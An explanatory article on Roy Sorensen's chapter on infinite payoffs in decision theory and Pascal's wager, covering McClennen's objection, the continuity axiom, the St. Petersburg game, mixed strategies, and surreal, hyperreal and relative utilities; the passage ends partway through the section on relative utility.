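# Roy Sorensen's "Infinite 'Decision' Theory" on infinite payoffs and Pascal's wager

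## Pascal's wager and what Sorensen's chapter argues

"Infinite 'Decision' Theory" is a chapter by the philosopher Roy Sorensen on infinite payoffs in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It appeared in 1994 in *Gambling on God*, an essay collection on Pascal's wager. In the wager, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) argued that a person should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. The usual rules of decision theory suit finite rewards, but they give odd answers, or none, when an option might bring an infinite reward.

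The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a coin toss pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If the coin is fair and the person cares only about the money and values every dollar equally, betting has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so betting maximizes expected utility.

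The answer depends on the probability as well as the prize. If the coin is biased and lands heads with probability p, the same bet is worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, which is positive only when p is greater than 1/11. With a prize of $1,000, the threshold falls to 1/1,001. A larger finite prize lowers the threshold but never removes it, so Pascal's argument needs an infinite prize.

### The wager as a decision problem

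Pascal's wager comes from the *Pensées*, an unfinished work that he left as notes pinned together. The note containing the wager is headed "Infinite—nothing". Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, that everyone must take a side anyway, and that people should therefore look at what they stand to gain and lose.

Pascal's note combines at least three arguments, by Jordan's (1998) count in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*. Pascal first argues, without using probabilities, that a person who wagers for God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing otherwise. An imagined opponent answers that he may "wager too much", since a religious life requires sacrifices. Pascal then supposes that the chances are even. At those odds, he argues, it would be foolish not to stake one life to win three, and salvation offers an eternity of happy life. Finally, he drops the assumption of even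 odds and relies on the prize being infinite. Philosophers usually mean this last version by "Pascal's wager".

Alan Hájek presents the wager as a table and three premises in *Pascal's Wager*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Here p is the probability that God exists.

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
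| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

1. The payoffs are those in the table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.
2. A rational person gives God's existence a positive probability.
3. A rational person takes the option with the greatest expected utility, when there is one.

The conclusion is that a rational person wagers for God. Authors differ on what wagering involves. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, understands it as taking steps that one hopes will lead to full belief, while Hájek and Jackson also count acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment.

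The calculation needs rules for handling ∞, and the extended real numbers supply them. These are the ordinary real numbers with plus and minus infinity added, one above every real number and the other below. Adding any real number to ∞ gives ∞. Multiplying ∞ by any positive number also gives ∞, and multiplying it by zero gives zero. The difference ∞ − ∞ has no defined value. With these rules the two expected utilities are:

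- Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is finite

Suppose someone thinks the probability that God exists is one in a million. If God does not exist, a religious life is worth −1,000 to this person and a worldly life is worth 1,000. If God exists, wagering against him is worth 0 and wagering for him is worth ∞. Wagering against God then has an expected utility of 999.999. Wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞, because a one-in-a-million chance of ∞ is already worth ∞, and subtracting 999.999 changes nothing. A probability of one in a trillion would give the same result. Because the size of the probability makes no difference, Pascal does not have to persuade anyone that God is likely to exist.

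The argument works for any positive real probability p, however small, but not if p is zero. For a strict atheist who sets p at zero, the infinite term vanishes, leaving a comparison between f₁ and f₃, and the premises don't imply that f₁ is larger. An infinitesimal probability, one above zero but smaller than every positive real number, also causes trouble. Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that if p were 1/∞ and ordinary arithmetic applied to it, wagering for God would be worth only about 1 + f₁.

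### The collection and McClennen's chapter

*Gambling on God: Essays on Pascal's Wager*, edited by Jeff Jordan, contains nine essays. Two are older papers, John Ryan's on Pascal's forerunners and Ian Hacking's on the logic of the wager. Richard Foley writes on pragmatic reasons for belief, Thomas Morris on the evidence for God, and Philip Quinn on moral objections to the wager. George Schlesinger and Jordan discuss the many-gods objection, which is that other possible gods may offer infinite rewards on conflicting terms. The last two essays, by Edward McClennen and Sorensen, concern decision theory. Golding (1996), reviewing the book in *Faith and Philosophy*, knew of no earlier collection of this kind and judged that only Quinn, McClennen and Sorensen had contributed entirely new work.

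McClennen's chapter, "Pascal's Wager and Finite Decision Theory", takes the opposite side from Sorensen's. Hacking regards the wager as the first well-understood contribution to decision theory, but the later theory rests on axioms that rule out Pascal's infinite payoff. McClennen concludes that the wager's first premise undermines its third, because a person who admits infinite utility loses the usual justification for maximizing expected utility. Golding accepts that the wager needs some framework of this sort but doubts that it has to be McClennen's Bayesian one, in which a person's preferences obey fixed axioms.

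Golding also disputes the common reading, held by Hacking, that Pascal meant the wager to work for any probability above zero. He thinks Pascal turned to payoffs only because he considered the evidence for and against God evenly balanced, and brought in infinite value to answer the worry about staking too much. Hájek leans toward Hacking's reading, citing Pascal's words "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss", which seem to cover long odds as well as even ones. The dispute matters for the history of the argument but does little to help decision theory. An even chance of an infinite reward also has infinite expected utility, so decision theorists still have to explain how to handle it.

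### Reports of Sorensen's argument

All the claims below about the content of Sorensen's chapter come from five published accounts of it, not from the chapter itself. Hájek wrote one of these accounts and co-wrote another, so the five are not fully independent.

Golding gives the fullest description of the chapter's main thesis. He calls the chapter "basically a plea" that decision theory must find a way to accommodate infinite value or utility, and adds that Sorensen is "not sure how". Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says more briefly and firmly that Sorensen "argues for 'infinite decision theory'". The two agree about the direction of the argument, but only Golding comments on how far Sorensen gets.

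Hájek makes his remark while discussing the continuity axiom, a standard assumption behind expected utility. If C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, the axiom requires some gamble between C and A that is exactly as good as B. An infinite prize violates it. Hájek argues that rational preferences need not obey continuity, then says that Sorensen "likewise" argues for an infinite theory. Hájek thus counts Sorensen among the defenders of infinite utility, but doesn't say whether Sorensen attacks the axiom directly or argues on other grounds. Hájek and Jackson also cite Sorensen on continuity, but their list includes McClennen and Richard Jeffrey, who both reject infinite utility, so the citation shows only that Sorensen discusses the problem.

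The chapter covers more than the wager's single infinite prize. Peter Vallentyne, in the bibliography to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), describes it as a survey of problems that arise "when pay-offs are infinite or when there are infinitely many finite pay-offs". Salvation, as Pascal presents it, is one outcome of infinite worth, whereas a dollar a day forever is an endless series of finite payoffs whose running total passes every finite amount. Vallentyne gets the chapter's year and the book's title slightly wrong, but he mentions a topic that the other four accounts leave out. Vallentyne, who has published technical work on infinite utility, finds the survey "highly accessible", whereas Golding, with undergraduate readers in mind, warns that both decision-theory chapters are hard for a beginner.

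Hájek credits Sorensen and Paul Weirich with a version of an objection to the rule of maximizing expected utility. The objection is based on variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. When the variance is large, a person may well end up with something much worse than the expected utility suggests, and the wager's variance is infinite.

The other report concerns ties, which arise because any positive chance of ∞ has the same expected utility, so the rule ranks a good chance of salvation no higher than a poor one. Schlesinger proposes breaking such ties by choosing the option most likely to bring salvation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sorensen objects that this principle is ad hoc. Bartha attributes the objection to both Sorensen and McClennen, and agrees with it unless the principle can be derived from a systematic account of preference. Hájek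 similarly explains the objection as saying that the principle lacks a foundation like the one that supports expected utility, but he offers this as "one way of putting" it, and Sorensen may have put it differently.

These reports are reasonably consistent. Golding describes Sorensen as convinced that decision theory must change but unsure how. A writer could easily reach that position by wanting the theory to admit infinite payoffs, doubting that expected utility is a safe guide to them, and finding the obvious repair arbitrary. None of the five accounts credits Sorensen with a finished replacement.

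### Why infinite utility and the wager are separate questions

Sorensen defends infinite utility, which McClennen attacks in order to attack the wager, but this does not make Sorensen a defender of the wager. Defending infinite utility means holding only that a coherent theory of choice can include it. The wager also requires that salvation actually have infinite utility and that wagering against God not lead to salvation as well, as it might if God forgives unbelievers. Golding mentions two other assumptions that the collection neglects, and even a complete mathematics of infinite payoffs would not settle either one. No essay in the collection, Sorensen's included, examines whether people must choose between believing that God exists and believing that God does not, and none adequately explains why belief should be necessary for infinite bliss, or even make it more likely.

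Several philosophers accept infinite utility but reject the wager. Hájek has argued for allowing infinite utilities into decision theory, but he is also one of the wager's best-known critics and holds that its conclusion does not follow from its premises. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) build a theory of infinite utility on the surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. They find the wager mathematically coherent but deny that it gives everyone a compelling reason to lead a religious life, regardless of how confident they are in God and in the alternatives.

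The wager can also be defended without infinite utility. Jordan, who edited the collection, later advised Pascal's defenders to use a finite utility instead. For the person who thought God's existence a one-in-a-million chance, a finite reward of two billion is enough to make wagering for God the better option, with the same figures for the other outcomes. Hájek and Jackson generalize this by noting that Pascal's audience contains only finitely many people. Among those who give God a positive probability, there is therefore a lowest probability, and a large enough finite reward makes up for it. This version keeps the continuity axiom and avoids McClennen's objection.

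Golding calls Sorensen's chapter "more charitable toward the Wager" than McClennen's, but a more charitable reader could still think that the wager fails. The objection from variance counts against Pascal's third premise. If the complaint about Schlesinger's principle is right, it removes one of the simplest ways to rescue the argument.

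## A sure dollar, a chance of salvation and endless finite goods

McClennen thinks infinite utility has no place in decision theory, and a choice involving a single dollar shows why. Suppose a person can take either a sure dollar or a gamble that brings salvation with probability p and nothing otherwise. Let salvation have a utility of ∞, the dollar 1 and nothing 0. The gamble then has an expected utility of (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × 0). The table compares this gamble with one on a finite prize worth a billion.

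| Chance of winning | Expected utility if the prize is worth ∞ | Expected utility if the prize is worth 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | ∞ | 500,000,000 |
| 1 in a billion | ∞ | 1 |
| 1 in 2 billion | ∞ | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sure dollar is worth 1 in every row. A one-in-a-billion chance of a finite prize worth a billion is exactly as good as the dollar. For any finite prize worth U, where U is greater than 1, the gamble and the dollar are equally good at p = 1/U. The continuity axiom requires such a probability. When the prize is ∞, there is none, because the gamble is better than the dollar at every positive probability and worse at zero. Hájek and Jackson compare the probability to a dial. As the person turns it down, the gamble stays better than the dollar until the chance of salvation reaches zero, when the gamble's value drops from ∞ to 0.

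Infinite utility also makes consolation prizes worthless. Under one of the usual axioms, which Bartha calls the better-prizes condition, improving one of a gamble's prizes improves the gamble, as long as the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the loser receives the dollar instead of nothing. At even odds the expected utility is (½ × ∞) + (½ × 1), which is still ∞. If the winning prize were a finite 1,000, the same change would raise the expected utility from 500 to 500.5. When the chance of salvation is one in a billion, the person will almost certainly get the losing prize, yet the expected utility is the same whether that prize is nothing, a dollar or a million dollars.

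### McClennen's argument and Jordan's finite wager

These failures matter because the axioms are the justification for maximizing expected utility. Bartha sets out five. A person's preferences must rank all the options consistently, satisfy the better-prizes condition, favour better chances of better prizes, treat a gamble over gambles according to the ordinary rules of probability, and be continuous. According to the expected utility theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy all five has a real-valued utility function in which the utility of every gamble equals its expected utility.

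McClennen, following Luce and Raiffa's work on games and decisions, understands rationality as satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. For a person who obeys the axioms, the option with the greatest expected utility is the one they most prefer, so choosing it is rational. Without the axioms, a gamble could be worth more or less to the person than its expected utility. An infinite utility violates the continuity, better-prizes and better-chances conditions. The wager therefore relies on the expected utility rule, whose usual justification excludes infinite payoffs. According to Bartha, McClennen leaves open whether someone could find and defend another rule for infinite values.

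Jordan bases his advice to use a finite wager on McClennen's objection. He allows that Pascal's defenders could try to justify the expectation rule without the standard axioms, but he thinks this would be very hard, especially for a one-time bet. He also sees a theological advantage in a finite reward, which is compatible with an afterlife outside time. Infinite utility, as he understands it, requires time in heaven because it comes from an endless succession of happy moments.

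A finite reward makes the wager persuasive to fewer people. In the earlier example, where a religious life leaves a person 2,000 units worse off if God does not exist, a reward of two million favours wagering for God only when the probability that he exists is above 1/1,001. Jordan expects a finite wager to persuade agnostics and, among atheists who give God some chance, roughly the upper third and a few of the middle third, but not the bottom third. Hájek and Jackson's point about finite audiences suggests that a large enough reward would persuade the rest too. But the utility of salvation is supposed to measure how much the listener values it, so an apologist can't simply raise the number until the argument works.

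### Whether rationality requires continuity

Hájek and Sorensen would rather change decision theory than give up infinite utility. This works only if a person can violate continuity without being irrational.

Some examples suggest that this is possible even when no prize is infinite. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* describes a well-off person who will not accept any risk of losing everything, however small, for the chance of an extra dollar. Continuity requires that some risk be small enough to be worth taking. A common textbook reply is that a risk of one in 10^1,000 may well be reasonable to take. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* grants this but points out that anyone defending continuity as a requirement of rationality has to show that refusing such a risk must be unreasonable. The fact that people regularly accept small risks doesn't show that they have to.

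The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* discusses a better defence of continuity, based on how utility is measured. Decision theorists commonly define utilities through choices between gambles. On this method, a prize is worth a billion times as much as a dollar if a one-in-a-billion chance of the prize is as good as the dollar. If no chance of salvation is exactly as good as a dollar, the method gives salvation no number, and talk of its utility may seem meaningless. Theorists can respond by defining utility in some other way, or by building a theory that explicitly rejects continuity, as Skala did in 1975. The defence shows that they need such an alternative, but not that a person with these preferences is irrational.

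*continuity axiom of vnm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats some violations of continuity as harmless and others as absurd. Its example of an absurd one is a person whose only aim is to have had, at some point, a chance of becoming world heavyweight champion. The post attributes the absurdity to the loss of continuity. But this person also doesn't care how large the chance is, which the better-chances condition already forbids.

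Jordan shows how infinite utilities can disrupt ordinary decisions. Suppose someone sees a remote chance of infinite harm both in carrying an umbrella and in leaving it at home. Both options then have an expected utility of −∞, so the weather forecast no longer matters. The consolation dollar likewise makes no difference, because adding a finite amount to an infinite expected utility doesn't change it.

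Continuity therefore seems the easiest of the broken axioms to give up. A person who values salvation infinitely won't exchange any real chance of it for a dollar, and insisting on continuity means saying that nobody may value anything that much. Indifference to a free dollar is much harder to defend. An infinite decision theory should drop continuity but keep the better-prizes condition, which requires numbers that, unlike ∞, change when a finite amount is added. Chen and Rubio prove a representation theorem for one such system, the surreal numbers.

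### One unit a day or two

The same problem arises without any single infinite prize. If one endless life yields one unit of utility a day and another yields two, their totals after 1,000 days are 1,000 and 2,000, and the gap widens by one unit every day. But both totals grow without limit, so both lives are worth ∞ in the extended real numbers. Vallentyne explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that anyone who measures value by adding it up must either stop doing so here or accept that the second life is no better than the first.

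Economists, and later philosophers, proposed comparing running totals instead. One life is at least as good as another if, from some day onward, its running total is always at least as great. A life with two units a day is then better than a life with one, and a life that starts badly can still be better if its total permanently overtakes the other's.

This principle makes the order of the days matter. Vallentyne compares these two streams:

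- 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The first stream is one unit better on the second day and equal on every other day, so it seems clearly better, and its running total stays one unit ahead. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, and rearranging the second produces the first. If rearranging the days doesn't change a stream's value, the two are equally good. No theory can both rank the first stream higher and ignore the order of the days. The running-total principle takes order into account whenever the rearrangement moves infinitely many days.

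*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, still adds up value but replaces ∞ with hyperreal numbers. These extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal ones, and mathematicians can build them from endless sequences of real numbers. The value of a stream is the hyperreal number represented by the sequence of its running totals. One unit a day gives 1, 2, 3, …, which represents the infinite number ω. Two units a day gives 2, 4, 6, …, or 2ω. If a life with one unit a day loses the first day's unit, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 2, …, or ω − 1.

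If salvation is worth ω, an even chance of it is worth ω/2 when the loser gets nothing and ω/2 + ½ when the loser gets a dollar, so the consolation dollar now counts. Continuity still fails for ordinary probabilities, because only a 1/ω chance of salvation would be as good as a sure dollar. The paper suggests either giving up the continuity axiom or allowing infinitesimal probabilities.

When hyperreal sums give a definite ranking of two streams, running totals give the same ranking. Hyperreal sums also measure how much better one stream is, which a person needs to know to compare gambles between streams. Like running totals, they are sensitive to timing. Putting a day worth 0 in front of the stream 1, 2, 3, … lowers its value by ω, because the new stream, 0, 1, 2, 3, …, is one unit worse on every day.

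Some streams have no definite value. For example, the running totals of 1, −2, 3, −4, … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and mathematicians have some freedom in choosing which sets are large. The stream is worth (ω + 1)/2 if the odd positions form a large set and −ω/2 if the even positions do. *Evaluating the Infinite* leaves such cases undecided. Jordan, who doubted that hyperreals would help the wager, thought Pascal's defenders should distrust any version that their grocer couldn't use. His complaint is fair for an argument meant for ordinary people, but it matters less to decision theory.

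### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes up on flip n, the player wins 2^n units.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^n | 1 |

Every possible flip adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. Yet the player has a one-in-two chance of winning only 2 units and a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4. Early versions paid in money, and Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. Modern versions avoid this answer by stating the prizes in utility. Some theorists put an upper limit on utility, which makes the game's value finite.

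Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, since no bank could cover every prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek and Smithson reply that the offer has infinite expected utility if there is even a tiny probability that it is genuine.

Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game however the coin lands, but both have an expected utility of ∞, so expected utility doesn't rank the Petrograd game higher. Colyvan proposes subtracting one game's prize from the other's for each result, then taking the expectation of the differences. The difference is always 1, so the Petrograd game comes out ahead by 1. This method doesn't show that the consolation dollar makes a gamble better, because when both gambles can end in salvation, the subtraction gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

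Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask what the game is worth to Lin, an imaginary person who values every dollar equally and judges finite gambles by their expected value. She also prefers any option that is certain to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. A shortened game that pays nothing if the first n flips are all tails is worth n dollars to her. The full game is never worse than the shortened one and might be better, so it is worth more than n dollars, whatever n is. For example, she prefers even a game cut off after 1,001 flips to a sure $1,000.

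If Lin owns something worth more than any finite amount of money, she would be foolish to exchange it for a ticket to the St. Petersburg game, which is certain to pay a finite amount. The game is better than every sure finite good and worse than every sure infinite one. Since every sure good is one or the other, no outcome could be worth exactly as much as the game. Russell and Isaacs argue that larger number systems can't solve this, because a sure outcome with any proposed value would still be either better or worse than the game.

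Lin's preferences can also make her waste money. Suppose she has a ticket for one St. Petersburg game, and a stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a second game, played with a separate coin, in exchange for it. She pays $50 for a ride to the meeting. On arrival she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than $116 or any other finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, and she could have worked this out before leaving.

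Russell and Isaacs blame this kind of preference rather than infinite utility itself. Their proposed requirement on rational preference allows infinitely good outcomes but rules out Lin's attitude to the game. If they are right, a theory could treat salvation as infinitely good without giving the St. Petersburg game infinite value. The two kinds of problem that Vallentyne says Sorensen surveyed, those with infinite payoffs and those with infinitely many finite payoffs, may then need different solutions.

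*Evaluating the Infinite* does give the game an infinite value, log₂(ω) rounded down to a whole number. This is greater than every finite number but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of one unit a day forever is better than the game. But Russell and Isaacs's objection still applies. By the same method, an endless life with one unit of utility on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and none on other days, is worth as much as the game, even though anyone who gave up that life to play the game would be certain to win only a finite amount. The paper acknowledges the problem and tentatively suggests abandoning the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible results, though it grants that this has a drawback.

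The method also has trouble when every prize in the game is doubled. The game's value should double, but the paper's formula gives 2 less than that. The paper suggests adding up the prizes in order of probability instead, but does not develop this idea fully.

### A bet made only once

Even if we could calculate infinite expectations perfectly, they might not be a good guide to a single choice. A common reason for maximizing expected utility is that it gives good results in the long run. This relies on the laws of large numbers, under which, roughly, the average result of a gamble approaches its expected utility as a person repeats it. Hájek notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the strong law assumes a finite expectation, so it cannot support the wager. The weak law might allow an infinite one, but it too concerns long runs, and a person faces Pascal's choice only once.

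Even in a single gamble, expected utility is a sensible guide when the variance is small, because the result will probably be close to it. Hájek credits Weirich and Sorensen with the objection that the wager's variance is infinite. This objection grows stronger as the chance of salvation shrinks or the worst outcome gets worse. If someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that God exists, and values a religious life without God at −1,000, then betting on God has infinite expected utility but a 99.9999% chance of leaving them with −1,000.

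A finite wager faces a milder form of the objection. A one-in-a-million chance of a utility of two billion, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 2,000 but a standard deviation of about two million. Jordan can reply that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, their utilities already reflect their attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes such long shots will put a lower utility on the prize, so the spread of outcomes gives no further reason to refuse. A defender of infinite utility can't give this reply, because it depends on the expected utility theorem, which doesn't cover infinite values. They need either a new theorem that does or some other reason to trust expected utility in a bet made only once.

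## Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe

Someone who accepts Pascal's reasoning may still not want to lead a religious life. They could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, or buy a lottery ticket and wager for him only if it wins. Philosophers call it a mixed strategy when a chance event decides which action to take.

Suppose this person gives God's existence a probability of 0.1. If God does not exist, wagering for him by living a religious life is worth −1,000 to them, and wagering against him by living a worldly life is worth 1,000. If God exists, wagering for him is worth ∞ and wagering against him is worth 0. Wagering against God then has an expected utility of (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 1,000) = 900. The other options compare as follows.

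| Option | Chance of salvation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 in 10 | (0.1 × ∞) + (0.9 × −1,000) = ∞ |
| Wager for God if a coin lands heads | 1 in 20 | (½ × ∞) + (½ × 900) = ∞ |
| Wager for God if a one-in-a-million ticket wins | 1 in 10 million | (0.000001 × ∞) + (0.999999 × 900) = ∞ |

The ticket holder will almost certainly go on living a worldly life, yet the ticket has the same expected utility as a lifelong religious commitment. Pascal's third premise is that people should take the option with the greatest expected utility, but here three options tie.

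### From Jeffrey's comparison to an invalid argument

Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) traces this objection to Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Jeffrey compared an act that gives a .99 chance of heaven with one that gives a .01 chance. Anyone who wants to go to heaven should strongly prefer the better chance, but .99 × ∞ and .01 × ∞ are both ∞. Duff (1986) argued that whatever a person does, there is some chance they will come to believe in God, so every course of action has infinite expected utility. He concluded that he had no reason to try to make himself more likely to believe.

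Hájek argues that the wager is therefore invalid, since its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. A defender might answer that Hájek has instead rejected the first premise, because Pascal's table lists only two options. Hájek replies that decision theorists normally list only the basic actions in a table and take the mixtures for granted, because the table already determines the mixtures' expected utilities. He adds that it may not matter much whether we call the argument invalid or its first premise false, as the argument fails either way.

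Hájek extends the problem to every action by using regularity, the principle that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. Regularity supports Pascal's premise that God's existence has a positive probability. But it also means that someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer must allow some chance that they will end up wagering for God. Going for a beer therefore has infinite expected utility, and so does worshipping the devil. If all actions are equally good, practical reasoning is useless. Hájek takes this to refute either decision theory or the use of ∞ in it. The charge of invalidity doesn't depend on regularity, since the coin toss is enough to establish it.

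Hájek and Jackson describe a point that Hájek added in 2024. A person who is still thinking about the wager might end up wagering for God, so thinking about it already has infinite expected utility, and they may as well keep thinking. Some philosophers hold that people can't rationally assign probabilities to their own choices while making them. On that view, the expected utility of continuing to deliberate is undefined. Hájek rejects the view, but points out that it wouldn't save Pascal's argument, because the infinite expected utility of wagering is not greater than an undefined one.

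### Rolling the die again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks mixed strategies lead to belief anyway. Suppose an atheist rolls a six-sided die and will believe in God only if it lands on 1. After any other result, the atheist faces the same choice as before, so Monton argues that if it was rational to roll the first time, it is rational to roll again. The chance of still not believing is (5/6)^10, or about 0.16, after ten rolls and about one in 9,000 after 50. Someone who keeps rolling will eventually believe, with probability 1, so they might as well believe now.

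Hájek had anticipated part of this in an endnote, where he says a person who loses the toss still has infinite expected utility whatever they do next. Monton calls this a mistake. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it has lost. Likewise, a failed roll leaves the atheist with an ordinary atheist's prospects.

Monton is right if people can believe or disbelieve at will, and if an atheist who decides not to believe has no chance of believing later. But Hájek's endnote assumes that every action leaves some chance of believing later, and Monton concedes that his reply doesn't help against that claim. His argument also depends on the atheist using the same die every time, which the expected utility rule does not require. An atheist could take a 1-in-4 chance of believing, then 1 in 9, then 1 in 16, and so on. Each gamble has infinite expected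 utility, but the chance of having lost them all is 3/4 after the first, 2/3 after the second and 5/8 after the third, and it never falls below 1/2.

Monton also raises a problem of his own, which is that an atheist could decide to start believing in 50 years. If they have some chance of living that long, the plan has infinite expected utility, and there is no roll whose failure could change that.

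### Schlesinger's rule and Sorensen's dissent

Schlesinger's rule would break all these ties. In a passage that Bartha quotes, he wrote that when expected utilities are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability". Wagering outright gives the best chance of salvation, so the rule favors it over the coin, the ticket and the 50-year delay.

For finite prizes, Schlesinger's rule is the better-chances condition: of two gambles with the same prizes, prefer the one more likely to give the better prize. Jeffrey's example shows that ∞ breaks this condition, and Schlesinger's rule extends it to infinite prizes. Most people would probably agree with the result. In the blog post *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, Askell (2012) imagines St Peter offering two doors. One leads to heaven, and the other gives a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven and otherwise annihilation.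 In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers (2019) similarly compare a 0.999999 chance of an eternal reward with a 0.000001 chance of the same reward. It is hard to believe that a rational person would be indifferent in either case.

Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight, but notes that Sorensen dissents. Hájek also points out that Pascal never used the rule, so adding it produces a new argument and doesn't make the original valid. Bartha reads Sorensen's complaint that the rule is ad hoc as a demand for a systematic account of preference behind it. The example of St Peter's doors doesn't meet this demand. It shows that a good theory should favour the better chance, but doesn't explain why a theory that otherwise goes by expected utility should switch to probability when the numbers become infinite.

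A result in Bartha's appendix answers part of the complaint. He proves that the better-chances condition follows from other axioms, chiefly the better-prizes condition. Wagering outright is the same as tossing a coin and wagering for God whichever way it lands. The mixed strategy replaces wagering for God on tails with wagering against him. For anyone who prefers wagering for God, that is a worse prize, so the mixed strategy is a worse gamble no matter how good salvation is.

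The preference for wagering outright is therefore not arbitrary. But Schlesinger lacks a measure of value that matches this preference and a reason to maximize that measure.

His rule is also harder to apply than it looks. Hájek and Jackson ask what options a person has if they can't simply decide to wager. The best option might be to try to wager, to intend to wager, or to do something else, and the rule gives no way to work out which of these is most likely to succeed.

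### Doubt about the tie

Askell has another reply that doesn't rely on Schlesinger's rule, and *Life after death for Pascal's Wager?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains it more fully. The tie depends on the claims that any positive probability times ∞ is ∞, and that people should therefore be indifferent between a large and a small chance of an infinite reward. Suppose someone is 99% sure of both claims and gives the remaining 1% to the view that a higher chance of the reward is better. The two claims give them no reason to prefer either the coin toss or the outright wager to the other, but the remaining view favours the outright wager, so even a little doubt breaks the tie.

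This works if those are the only views the person takes seriously. But they may also give some weight to McClennen's view that no reward has infinite utility. On that view, if the reward is small enough, wagering against God is the best option and the coin toss is better than wagering for God outright. Askell could reply that infinite stakes outweigh finite ones, but she would then need a rule for weighing one decision theory against another, and Sorensen could fairly ask what justifies that rule.

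### Surreal utilities

The surreal numbers provide a measure that agrees with the better-chances condition. The mathematician John Conway defined each surreal number by two sets of earlier numbers, a left set and a right set, with the new number falling between them. Two empty sets give 0. If only the right set is empty, a left set containing just 0 gives 1, and a left set containing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end gives ω, an infinite number. Surreal numbers follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω/2 is less than ω.

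If salvation is worth ω, the options no longer tie.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 0.1ω − 900 |
| Coin toss | 0.05ω |
| One-in-a-million ticket | 0.0000001ω + 899.9982 |
| Wager against God | 900 |

The finite terms favour the ticket, but any ordinary fraction of ω outweighs them. Going for a beer may still have infinite expected utility, but less than wagering for God has.

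Hájek proposed this version himself. As Bartha notes, however, he did not prove that people with such preferences should maximize expected surreal utility, so Sorensen's complaint would still apply. Chen and Rubio later supplied a proof. Their representation theorem, which covers finite sets of gambles, has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
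- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- **Surreal continuity:** if y ranks between x and z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y, though its probabilities may be surreal numbers.

A person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if they rank every gamble by its expected utility under some assignment of surreal utilities. Independence distinguishes the coin toss from the outright wager. Surreal continuity replaces the ordinary continuity axiom by allowing infinitesimal probabilities such as 1/ω.

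Chen and Rubio explain what an infinitesimal probability could mean by imagining a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Rene would gladly accept a free ticket with a $10 prize, but wouldn't pay any amount for it, however small. Her probability of winning must be above zero, since she wants the ticket, but below every positive real number.

Some people might refuse any sum of money if taking it reduced their chance of salvation even infinitesimally. Chen and Rubio acknowledge that their theory can't represent these preferences, which violate surreal continuity.

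### Relative utilities

Bartha gives up continuity altogether and keeps the other standard axioms. He replaces the single utility number with relative utility, which measures how much better one outcome is than another from a fixed base point. For ordinary utilities, the utility of A relative to B, with base point Z, is:

(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

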